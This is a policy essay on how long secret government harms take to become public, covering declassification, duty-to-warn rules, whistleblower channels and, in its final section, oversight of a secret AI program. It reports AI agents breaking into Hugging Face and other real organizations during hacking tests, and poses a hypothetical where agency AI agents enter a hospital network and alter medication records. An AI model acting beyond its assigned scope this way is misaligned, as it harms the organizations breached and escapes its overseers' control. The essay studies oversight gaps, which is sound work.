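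The totals can prompt useful questions. After the bulk program ended, the NSA could still get the call records of approved suspects and their contacts from phone companies. The report published in May 2018 showed that the NSA had received about 534 million such records in 2017, up from 151 million the year before. That June the NSA announced it was deleting all the records it had obtained this way since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It shut down the replacement program in 2019.

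Totals reveal little about a surveillance method the public doesn't know about. While the bulk phone program was secret, the Justice Department published the number of applications it made under Section 215, reporting 212 for 2012. The phone program needed renewal about every 90 days, so roughly four of those applications covered most Americans' calls, but the total didn't distinguish them from the rest.

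The USA FREEDOM Act requires the government to release or summarize FISA court opinions that interpret the law in significant new ways. But if a program never goes before the court, as happened when the NSA began warrantless surveillance in October 2001, there is no opinion to release.

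## What a warning needs and how governments have disclosed quickly

When the government apologized for the plutonium injections in 1995, it was too late to help the patients. The disclosure still had value, because it established what the doctors had done and families later received money. People can hold a government to account decades after a harm, even though witnesses die and files disappear in the meantime. A warning has to arrive while there is still time to prevent or reduce the harm, so it depends on four conditions:

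1. Someone detects the danger.
2. The message reaches a person who can act on it.
3. That person believes it.
4. Enough time remains to act.

The fourth condition depends on how long the earlier ones take:

time until the harm − time to detect, approve and convince > time needed to act

In the invented missile case, suppose the propellant takes 120 days to reach the village's wells. The Air Force discovers the problem on day 10, and the village needs 30 days to arrange another water supply. Officials then have 80 days to approve a warning and convince the villagers. A request for declassification review would be too slow, because the agency is allowed a year to give its first answer.

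### A committee that can't speak

Suppose the Air Force tells a Senate committee about the wells in a closed briefing, and the senators believe it. They can question the general, hold back money or write a law. If that makes the Air Force truck in clean water, the warning has worked without any public disclosure. But if the villagers have to protect themselves by not drinking the water, telling only the committee doesn't help them.

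A secret briefing is most useful when the harm stops once the program stops. Even then, members of Congress who object need a majority, and they can't ask voters to help them win one. Senator Ron Wyden spent years in that position over the NSA's phone records program.

Since the late 1970s, House and Senate rules have let the intelligence committees start the process of publishing classified information. If the president objects, the full chamber decides whether to publish it. The House committee used its version of the rules in January 2018 for a memo attacking the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and Trump approved the release four days later. No committee appears to have used these rules to publish information that a president wanted kept secret.

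### Russia's plans for Ukraine

The best evidence that secret information can come out quickly is from the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. In early November 2021, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to tell Vladimir Putin and his advisers that Washington knew their plans, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. On December 3, 83 days before the invasion, the *Washington Post* quoted an unnamed official who said that Russia planned an offensive as soon as early 2022. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called the Biden administration's openness uncharacteristic. Under the ordinary 25-year rule, a secret report from 2021 would not be due for release until the end of 2046.

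Officials disclosed intelligence by "downgrading" it, which means lowering its classification so that more people can see it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once received one or two downgrade requests a month. Time magazine reported that it later received many more than that on some days, and that much of the work came from the White House. Staff there combined secrets with commercial satellite pictures, news reports and posts by battlefield bloggers.

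The difficulty was getting people to believe the warning. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), an account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes how the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, correctly foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine while other European services refused to believe it was coming. Both agencies wrongly expected Russia to take over quickly. Skeptics remembered that American officials had used intelligence selectively before, most damagingly to justify invading Iraq in 2003. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, an early assessment from a British defense institute, noted the danger that repeated alarms would seem like crying wolf.

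Although the disclosures did not prevent the war, they gave governments time to prepare a joint response and made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext. It is hard to say how much of that response depended on publication, because Washington was also briefing its allies in private.

### Separating the warning from its source

A person in danger usually needs to know what may happen, where and when, and what to do about it, but rarely which spy reported it. Officials can describe only the threat, remove details that few people could have known, and look for public evidence of the same facts. The agency whose source is at risk can check the wording before the warning goes out.

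During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy released photographs taken by U-2 spy planes. The Soviets already knew about the plane, which probably made the decision easier, according to War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*. The United States could not so freely publish information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for it and whom the Soviets executed in 1963.

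Removing the source from a warning does not always protect that source. If only four people attended a meeting, almost any accurate account of it could expose the one who talked. Removing the source also removes much of the proof. On February 3, 2022, the State Department announced that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack. When a reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman, Ned Price, answered that he was presenting declassified intelligence. The reporter reasonably replied that this was only an assertion.

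People don't need to trust the source of a warning if they can check it themselves. If the Air Force names the chemical in the propellant, the villagers can have their water tested.

### The duty to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in July 2015, applies when an American intelligence agency has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the target, who need not be American, or whoever is responsible for protecting the target. It can hide where the information came from.

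Senior officials can waive the duty if, for example, the target already knows, there is no reasonable way to reach the target, or a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. The last ground is understandable but gives agencies a lot of discretion. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued for records showing whether American agencies had tried to warn him. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the agencies refuse to say whether they had such records, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies had done their duty.

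A warning to Russia met at least three of the four conditions. On March 7, 2024, the American embassy in Moscow said extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials later said they had also warned the Russian authorities under the duty-to-warn policy. On March 19 Putin publicly called such warnings blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Russia's security services may have taken the warning more seriously than Putin's remark suggests, but concertgoers had heard their president dismiss such warnings.

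The directive would not help the villagers, because nobody intends to poison them. It covers murderers and kidnappers, and a leaking missile is neither.

### Cyber advisories and software flaws

In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in four allied countries published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. The group had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier, so the first condition, detection, had taken a long time. The advisory listed technical signs of the intrusion and ways to remove it. A water company could search its own systems for those signs without knowing how the agencies had found them.

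Software flaws pose a harder choice, because an intelligence agency that finds one can use it to spy. If the agency tells the software's maker, the maker can protect everyone, but the agency may lose its way in. The White House published its rules for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. They work as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
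2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the flaw have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation to disclose or keep it.
4. If they disagree, they have seven business days to discuss it. A review board drawn from several departments then decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
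6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. The board reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and also considers relations with companies and foreign governments. This process resembles the balancing test that the Clinton White House rejected for classification in 1998, except that judges have no role in it.

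The rules have large exceptions. An agency that has promised a foreign partner or a private seller to keep a flaw secret may be unable to disclose it. Outsiders also see little of the results. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had decided in earlier years to keep secret, but did not say how many it still held.

EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built from a flaw in Microsoft Windows, shows the danger of waiting to disclose. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and on May 12 criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Many users still hadn't installed the fix after 59 days,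 and some might have done so sooner if they had known why it mattered.

### When the danger is the government's own

In Ukraine, and in the duty-to-warn and cyber advisory cases, the danger came from someone other than the U.S. government, and officials wanted people to know. Publishing Russia's plans also served American policy. Disclosing a software flaw is closer to disclosing a harm from the government's own program, because an agency has to give up something it values. The NSA disclosed the flaw behind EternalBlue when the theft of the tool had already made the secret less valuable and more dangerous.

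Much of the method would still work for harms the government itself caused. The Air Force could tell the villagers about their water without mentioning the missile's seeker. When there is an imminent threat to life, the executive order on classification lets an agency head share classified information with people who lack clearances, without declassifying it. People would probably believe a warning that the government had harmed them, because governments seldom make false accusations against themselves.

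Officials could have a fast way to send a warning and still not want to send it. A faster procedure would not have changed the minds of the officials who hid the plutonium injections for fear of lawsuits, and nobody outside the program knew enough to overrule them. An agency may also avoid looking for a danger that it would then have to report. The quick disclosures show that officials have the means to warn people, but they provide little evidence of what officials will do when a warning would expose their own conduct.

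### Channels inside the government

Someone who wants to raise an alarm about a secret program can try Congress or an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing from inside an agency. The president must report covert operations to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, and the two party leaders in each chamber. After 180 days, the president must tell the full committees or explain why he still can't. For the most sensitive military programs, the secretary of defense can limit reports to the senior members of the committees that oversee defense.

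These briefings may produce a record that leaders knew, which helps with accountability later, but they are a weak way to warn anyone. A member who hears of a danger can't ask an outside engineer about it or tell the people at risk, and everything the member knows about the danger comes from the officials running the program.

An inspector general can interview people and read files that a briefing leaves out. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, so a credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days.

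On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and forwarded it to the acting director of national intelligence on August 26. The director did not send it to Congress by the deadline, because Justice Department lawyers advised that the law didn't apply. Atkinson then told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed. They received it on September 25, and it became public the next day, 45 days after the officer filed it. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. The complaint came out much faster than it would have under any declassification rule, mainly because Atkinson told Congress that his superiors were withholding it.

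Two other laws protect employees of federal contractors who tell a member of Congress about, among other things, a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that workers who suffer reprisals can complain to an inspector general and later sue. It adds that these laws don't apply to intelligence agencies. A separate law bars reprisals at those agencies and leaves enforcement to the President. None of these laws lets a worker give secrets to the press. A contractor's engineer could safely tell a senator about the wells if she didn't mention the seeker.

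### The order of November 20, 2026

Contractors do much of the government's secret work, so Congress often needs their records. On November 20, 2026, 17 days after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). The order requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch.

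Federal contractors must also obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications confidential. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) notes that agencies must consider penalizing contractors who refuse, including by canceling their contracts or barring them from new ones. The order doesn't define a congressional request, so even an informal letter from one member might count.

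The order's stated reason is that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they can't rely on it staying confidential. This concern has some merit, since a contractor may not recognize what the government needs to protect. Under earlier presidents, contractors also consulted agencies before answering Congress, according to Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026). The law firm considers it new for an executive order to threaten penalties.

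Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Representative Jamie Raskin, the likely next chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called it "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

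Their case looks strongest where the order goes beyond the administration's legal advice. In August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege can cover a president's private advisers. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* lists the conditions for this protection: the communication must relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential. A contractor's pump logs showing how much propellant reached the wells would hardly qualify, but the order requires notice of requests about any of a contractor's government work.

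Congress can still issue subpoenas, and a company that ignores one risks prosecution for contempt. As Holland & Knight point out, executive privilege belongs to the government, and a court upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, even though he believed the privilege covered him. Justice Department opinions say that officials who withhold information on the president's orders can't be prosecuted for contempt, but none of them mentions contractors. According to Tillipman, whistleblower laws also don't protect a company that loses its contract for answering Congress.

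The requirement to notify may harm warnings more than the power to withhold does, because the agency running a dangerous program would learn of an inquiry before Congress saw any records. The order also sets no deadline for deciding what to withhold, and lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* warned that this could delay investigations. A contractor could hold back the pump logs for months while waiting for an answer, even if nothing in them is privileged.

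Law firms writing on December 1 were still waiting for guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, and no court appears to have ruled on the order by then. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

### Choosing what to release

A president who can declassify records quickly can choose to release only the ones that help him. Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026) reported that Trump said on July 1, 2026, that Bill Pulte, his acting director of national intelligence, had wide permission to declassify records, including any about the 2020 election. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a former official who feared that a careless release could expose hacking tools, damage foreign relationships or get people killed.

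On July 16, the day of the planned release, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the heads of four intelligence and law enforcement agencies to object to what they called "a transparently partisan political exercise". That evening, 15 days after his public remarks, Trump gave a speech about election security and presented a large set of declassified reports as evidence of a broken system.

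According to SpyTalk's *SpyWeek*, the documents included some real news about Chinese espionage and a September 2020 assessment that Russian agents were trying to help Trump win, which he has always denied. The newsletter cites a Politico report that Pulte had wanted to name intelligence officials accused of hiding election interference, and that White House staff feared for their lives. Releasing many documents at once let readers find some that contradicted the speech, but they couldn't tell what the government had left out.

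Halperin and Hoffman wrote in *Secrecy and the Right to Know* (1976) that presidents have made "impromptu, politically motivated disclosures" since the beginning. They wanted Congress to limit the president's choice by listing information the government must always publish, such as the fact that American troops are in combat, the countries where it stores nuclear weapons, and official actions that break the law. Battle plans and the identities of spies would usually stay secret. Everything else would be public unless the likely harm to national security clearly outweighed the information's value for debate.

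Such a duty would apply even when officials didn't want to warn anyone, but someone in the government would still have to admit that a secret program belonged on the list. In 2001 the officials running the warrantless interceptions had a Justice Department opinion that the program was legal, so they could have told themselves they had nothing to report.

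## Whether disclosure could come in time for a secret AI program

Part of the American government's work on artificial intelligence is already secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't mention sharing them with anyone else. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

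The secrecy extends well beyond the test results. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary part of the system. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

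The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the US government's secret AI evaluation framework. The government quickly produced 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026) read them and reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of them were blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

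ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified systems.

No one has established that a secret American AI program is hurting anybody, and much of the work on classified networks is probably routine. But if a program did cause harm, the people affected would depend, to learn of it, on the same system of secrecy that kept the plutonium injections and the phone records program from the public.

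### The argument in four premises

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency starts a secret program in January 2027 that uses AI agents, software that can carry out long tasks by itself, to search foreign computer networks for weaknesses. In March, some of the agents get into an American hospital chain's network by mistake and alter patients' medication records. If nobody intervenes, the agency's records of the incident are due for automatic declassification on December 31, 2052.

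The case for pessimism can be put in four premises:

1. A public warning must arrive while people can still prevent or reduce the harm.
2. Harms in classified programs have become public after years or decades.
3. AI capabilities change within months.
4. A secret AI program would fall under the same rules as earlier secret programs.

If all four are true, the argument goes, official disclosure would come too late to warn the public.

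A warning must arrive in time, but it doesn't always have to be public. The hospital chain could correct its records after one phone call from the agency, and the public could learn of the incident later without the delay harming any patient.

The argument also has a gap, because the harm from a particular program may last for years even if AI capabilities change within months. Disclosure comes too late only if the harm is finished or irreversible before the public hears of it. The argument is strong for altered medication records, which could kill someone within days. But if the agency used an AI model to choose whom to stop at airports, and the model kept confusing people who had similar names, that mistake could last as long as the bulk collection of phone records did. Someone wrongly selected would still benefit from learning about it after four years, even if the agency had replaced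 the model several times.

The argument is therefore much stronger for fast harms than for slow ones. Nobody knows which kind a secret AI program would be more likely to cause, because there is no known case of such a program causing either.

### How long people waited

The table compares the lags in earlier secret programs with those in four sets of AI incidents from 2026 that did not involve classified programs. Both lags run from the start of the harm.

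| Case | Classified? | Public lag | Official lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections, 1945 | Yes | 26 to 41 years | About 26 years |
| SHAMROCK telegrams, 1945 | Yes | About 30 years | About 30 years |
| Green Run radiation release, 1949 | Yes | About 36 years | About 36 years |
| Goldsboro near miss, 1961 | Yes | Under 9 years | Up to about 53 years |
| Hydrogen bomb lost off Okinawa, 1965 | Yes | About 15 years | About 15 years |
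| Soviet war scare, 1983 | Yes | Up to 21 years | About 32 years |
| Interceptions without court orders, 2001 | Yes | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| Bulk phone records, 2001 | Yes | 4 to 12 years | Nearly 12 years |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | 5 days | No government secret |
| Access to Medicare in Australia, June 2026 | No | 12 weeks, until Australia heard | No government secret |
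| Breaches in Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | No | 3 to 4 months | No government secret |
| Breaches in Google's tests | No | Months | No government secret |

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

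Even a four-month delay is only a twelfth as long as the shortest delay among the secret programs. But classification doesn't explain the whole difference, because in most of the secret cases in the table, the people affected could not perceive the harm themselves. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see that someone had broken in, much as the people of Palomares could see a bomber fall from the sky.

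The historical cases are also a poor sample. Harms that are still hidden have no disclosure date to enter in the table, which makes delays look too short. But secrets that leaked within a week are less likely to attract historians, which makes delays look too long. The two programs from 2001 are probably the best guide to the present because they began in the era of email and digital leaks. They took four to 12 years to become public, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

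Some AI companies now face legal deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

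These reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law, so the public may not learn of an incident soon after it is reported. The deadline also depends on when the company discovers the incident, so a company that overlooks a breach for three months can still comply by reporting it promptly after discovering it.

Neither law would help the hospital chain much. A state can't make a federal intelligence agency report to it, and the company that supplied the agents couldn't put classified details in a report to state officials.

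### What changes during the delay

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research group that tests AI models, put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so this series can't show how much longer the tasks have become since then.

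Other evidence suggests that progress has continued. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive problems that people can solve. The best AI model at the time scored about 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by early December, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

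In 2026 both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that the length of task was doubling about every four months. The number of doublings during a delay is then

doublings = length of the delay ÷ doubling time

Twelve weeks is about 2.8 months, and four years is 48 months:

2.8 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.7 doublings

48 ÷ 4 = 12 doublings

After 12 weeks, or 0.7 doublings, a model could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long, so a warning that late would still describe systems fairly similar to the ones in use. After four years, or 12 doublings, the tasks would be 4,096 times as long. The four-year figure depends heavily on the doubling time. If that were seven months instead of four, roughly the average between 2019 and 2025, four years would bring about 6.9 doublings and tasks about 116 times as long.

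Even the four-year calculation is only a rough illustration. If a model could do a 16-hour task today, 12 doublings would bring it to a task that takes one person 33 years of work, and no one has measured performance on tasks nearly that long.

Continuing the calculation to 25 years gives an absurd result. After 75 doublings, a model could complete a task that would take a person about five billion times the age of the universe. The trend covers only about seven years of models, and its speed has already changed. It also depends on money, computer chips and electricity, none of which can keep growing at that rate for decades. So the calculation can't be used to predict what AI will be like in 2052, when a secret from 2027 is due for release. That prediction isn't needed, because the agency will almost certainly have retired the system by then.

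An old warning can still be useful if newer systems have the same fault. A four-year-old report that agents tend to stray into networks outside their assignment would matter to anyone using their successors, though outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the problem had since been fixed.

### Whether the same rules would apply

The executive order on classification sets no special deadline for declassifying AI records, so an official could keep the report on the hospital incident secret for up to 25 years, or longer with an exemption.

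But the government doesn't control access to AI as it once controlled access to plutonium. In 1947 scientists outside the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't obtain plutonium, so they couldn't repeat the commission's experiments. A secret AI program would probably use a version of a commercial model, and outside researchers could find some of the same faults in the public version.

A dispute over Anthropic's models suggests that people outside the government can learn a good deal about what such AI systems can do. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the administration ordered the company in June to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected that the Mythos models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and many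 said they regularly used other models for the same work. However, outsiders can't see which networks an agency has told its agents to search.

They may also get less help from official tests than they once did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The following month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, though it was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the order came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

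In November the center was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Peruvian newspaper's version of an Associated Press story. It had not gone completely silent. In October its partner Scale AI published a test of how models handle chemistry questions that could serve harmful purposes, along with results for about 30 models, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The center had changed its name by then.)

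The pause shows that an agency can keep safety findings from the public without classifying them, and an unpublished, unclassified report has no declassification date.

### Who might know sooner

The argument concerns official release and barely covers leaks, which exposed both surveillance programs of 2001. Secrets about AI have already leaked too. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that a draft of the June order appeared in Politico 11 days before Trump signed a nearly identical text.

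A more serious example is a test of the Mythos model on classified government systems. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

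The public therefore heard about a possible danger to secret systems in the same year the model was released, much sooner than with the older programs. But the two accounts it heard differ on the most important point: the senator's implies that the systems were wide open to attack, while the official's implies only that they had flaws an attacker might or might not have been able to use. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, though an official summary of the test could have cleared this up.

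Leaks also require someone who knows the secret and is willing to risk a career or prison. SHAMROCK stayed hidden for 30 years even though three companies took part. A future program might have fewer people who could leak it, because AI agents would do much of the work.

Overseers with security clearances may have a better chance of acting in time. In 2004 a few officials forced changes to the warrantless surveillance program within weeks, without any publicity. If an inspector general learned of the altered medication records, she could press the agency that day to stop its agents and call the hospital chain. The pessimistic argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only public disclosure.

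But overseers can only act on what they can find and understand. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to El Comercio. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in June that the administration had cut the staff of the federal cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also said that a purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could make the testing harder to coordinate.

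The June order adds little oversight. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that it requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors. She also says that no one can obtain the criteria or the results through FOIA. Protect Democracy filed a request and a lawsuit, but the blacked-out pages suggest that she was right about the likely outcome.

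Sometimes a program's effects will reveal it. Four days before OpenAI realized its agents were involved, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The hospital chain might likewise notice that records had been changed and warn patients without knowing who was responsible. This works only when the damage is visible. A traveler whom an AI system had flagged by mistake would know that officials kept stopping her, but she might never suspect that software was the reason.

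### When a warning could help an attacker

Publishing too much about a dangerous capability can spread it. A detailed account of how the agents broke into the hospital chain would help criminals break into others. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than many in this report's earlier cases, because anyone with a capable AI model might be able to use the information within hours.

Officials and companies have tried to manage this risk. On November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that unreleased AI models had found a theoretical attack on a form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It had first shown the results to the government and outside cryptographers, and it said they had no practical consequences for current security systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

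Two days later, the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the joint statement did not say which systems the discoveries affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and wrote that it was "a big deal" but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

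This confused many people, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement to calm people down. They said the weaknesses they had found didn't affect the newest standards, and that they had consulted the government about "what to disclose and when".

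The best evidence against the pessimistic argument is that officials warned the public about AI while there was still time to act, and withheld the dangerous details. People could follow the advice to change their encryption without knowing what the weakness was. The delay can't be measured, because no one has said publicly when the companies made their discoveries.

The episode is less reassuring about a secret government program. The companies made the discoveries and brought them to the government, which had good reason to want stronger encryption. By contrast, the agency in the hospital case would have to report its own mistake. The vague wording also left readers unable to judge how serious the danger was. Some panicked, and others may take the next warning less seriously.

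### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to set earlier dates for reviewing secrets about AI. The Moynihan Commission proposed a 10-year limit unless officials renewed the secrecy, but that would be far too slow for a safety problem in an AI system. The government's rules for software flaws are a better model because they require officials to review the flaws they keep secret every year. Even a year allows three doublings at the recent rate, so a safety finding might need review every three or four months.

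Officials could do this without a new law or order, because existing rules already let them end secrecy at a chosen date or event. They could choose the day a publicly available model reaches the same capability, since adversaries could then study that model themselves. The main drawback is the extra work for agencies' few reviewers, who might renew the secrecy each time without reading much. Limiting the quick reviews to safety findings would make the work more manageable.

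Other proposals would separate the government's findings from its methods. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but wants them to publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. A coalition of groups from the left and right has also called for the framework's publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

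In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that the center had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. Budd also supported the NSA's part in the testing, so people can favor more publication without wanting the intelligence agencies to withdraw.

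Publishing findings while keeping methods secret would work well in many cases. The NSA could say whether Mythos had broken into classified systems without naming the systems or describing their flaws. There are good reasons to keep the test private. Hickok grants that a published benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make a high score less meaningful. Scale AI handled this by announcing its chemistry test and the results but withholding the test data.

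Even a bare finding can reveal too much. If the NSA announced that one model was far better than the rest at breaking into military networks, foreign spies would know which model to steal. That is a reason to withhold that particular finding, but not to hide the definitions or the names of the agencies' outside partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses another weakness of the June order, which lets the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the classified assessments. These centers work under long-term government contracts and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would have no financial interest in a model's result.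 Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less to expose a program that was causing harm. The centers depend on the government for their funding, and under the proposal they would examine models, not the secret programs that use them. An assessor could test an agent, find it safe to use, and never learn that it had later entered a hospital's network.

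The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants to expand what companies must disclose to include any AI system, at any stage of development, that is as capable as the developer's best on the classified benchmark. The government could then learn about a dangerous model before its release. The proposal appears meant to keep officials informed about companies, so it wouldn't help the public learn about the government's own programs.

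Six large technology companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant partly to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is what went wrong in the hospital case. But the accord is voluntary, and its milestones don't mention classified work. An auditor without a clearance couldn't see how an intelligence agency was using a company's model.

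None of these proposals would require the agency to tell the hospital chain what had happened. The government's existing duty to warn covers only deliberate threats, so it wouldn't apply to AI agents that had strayed by mistake. Congress could extend that duty to harm from the government's own AI systems and give agencies 72 hours, the limit New York sets for companies. The agency would tell the people affected what they needed to do and give the intelligence committees the full account. The hospital could then restore its records in March 2027, while the program's purpose stayed secret until 2052.
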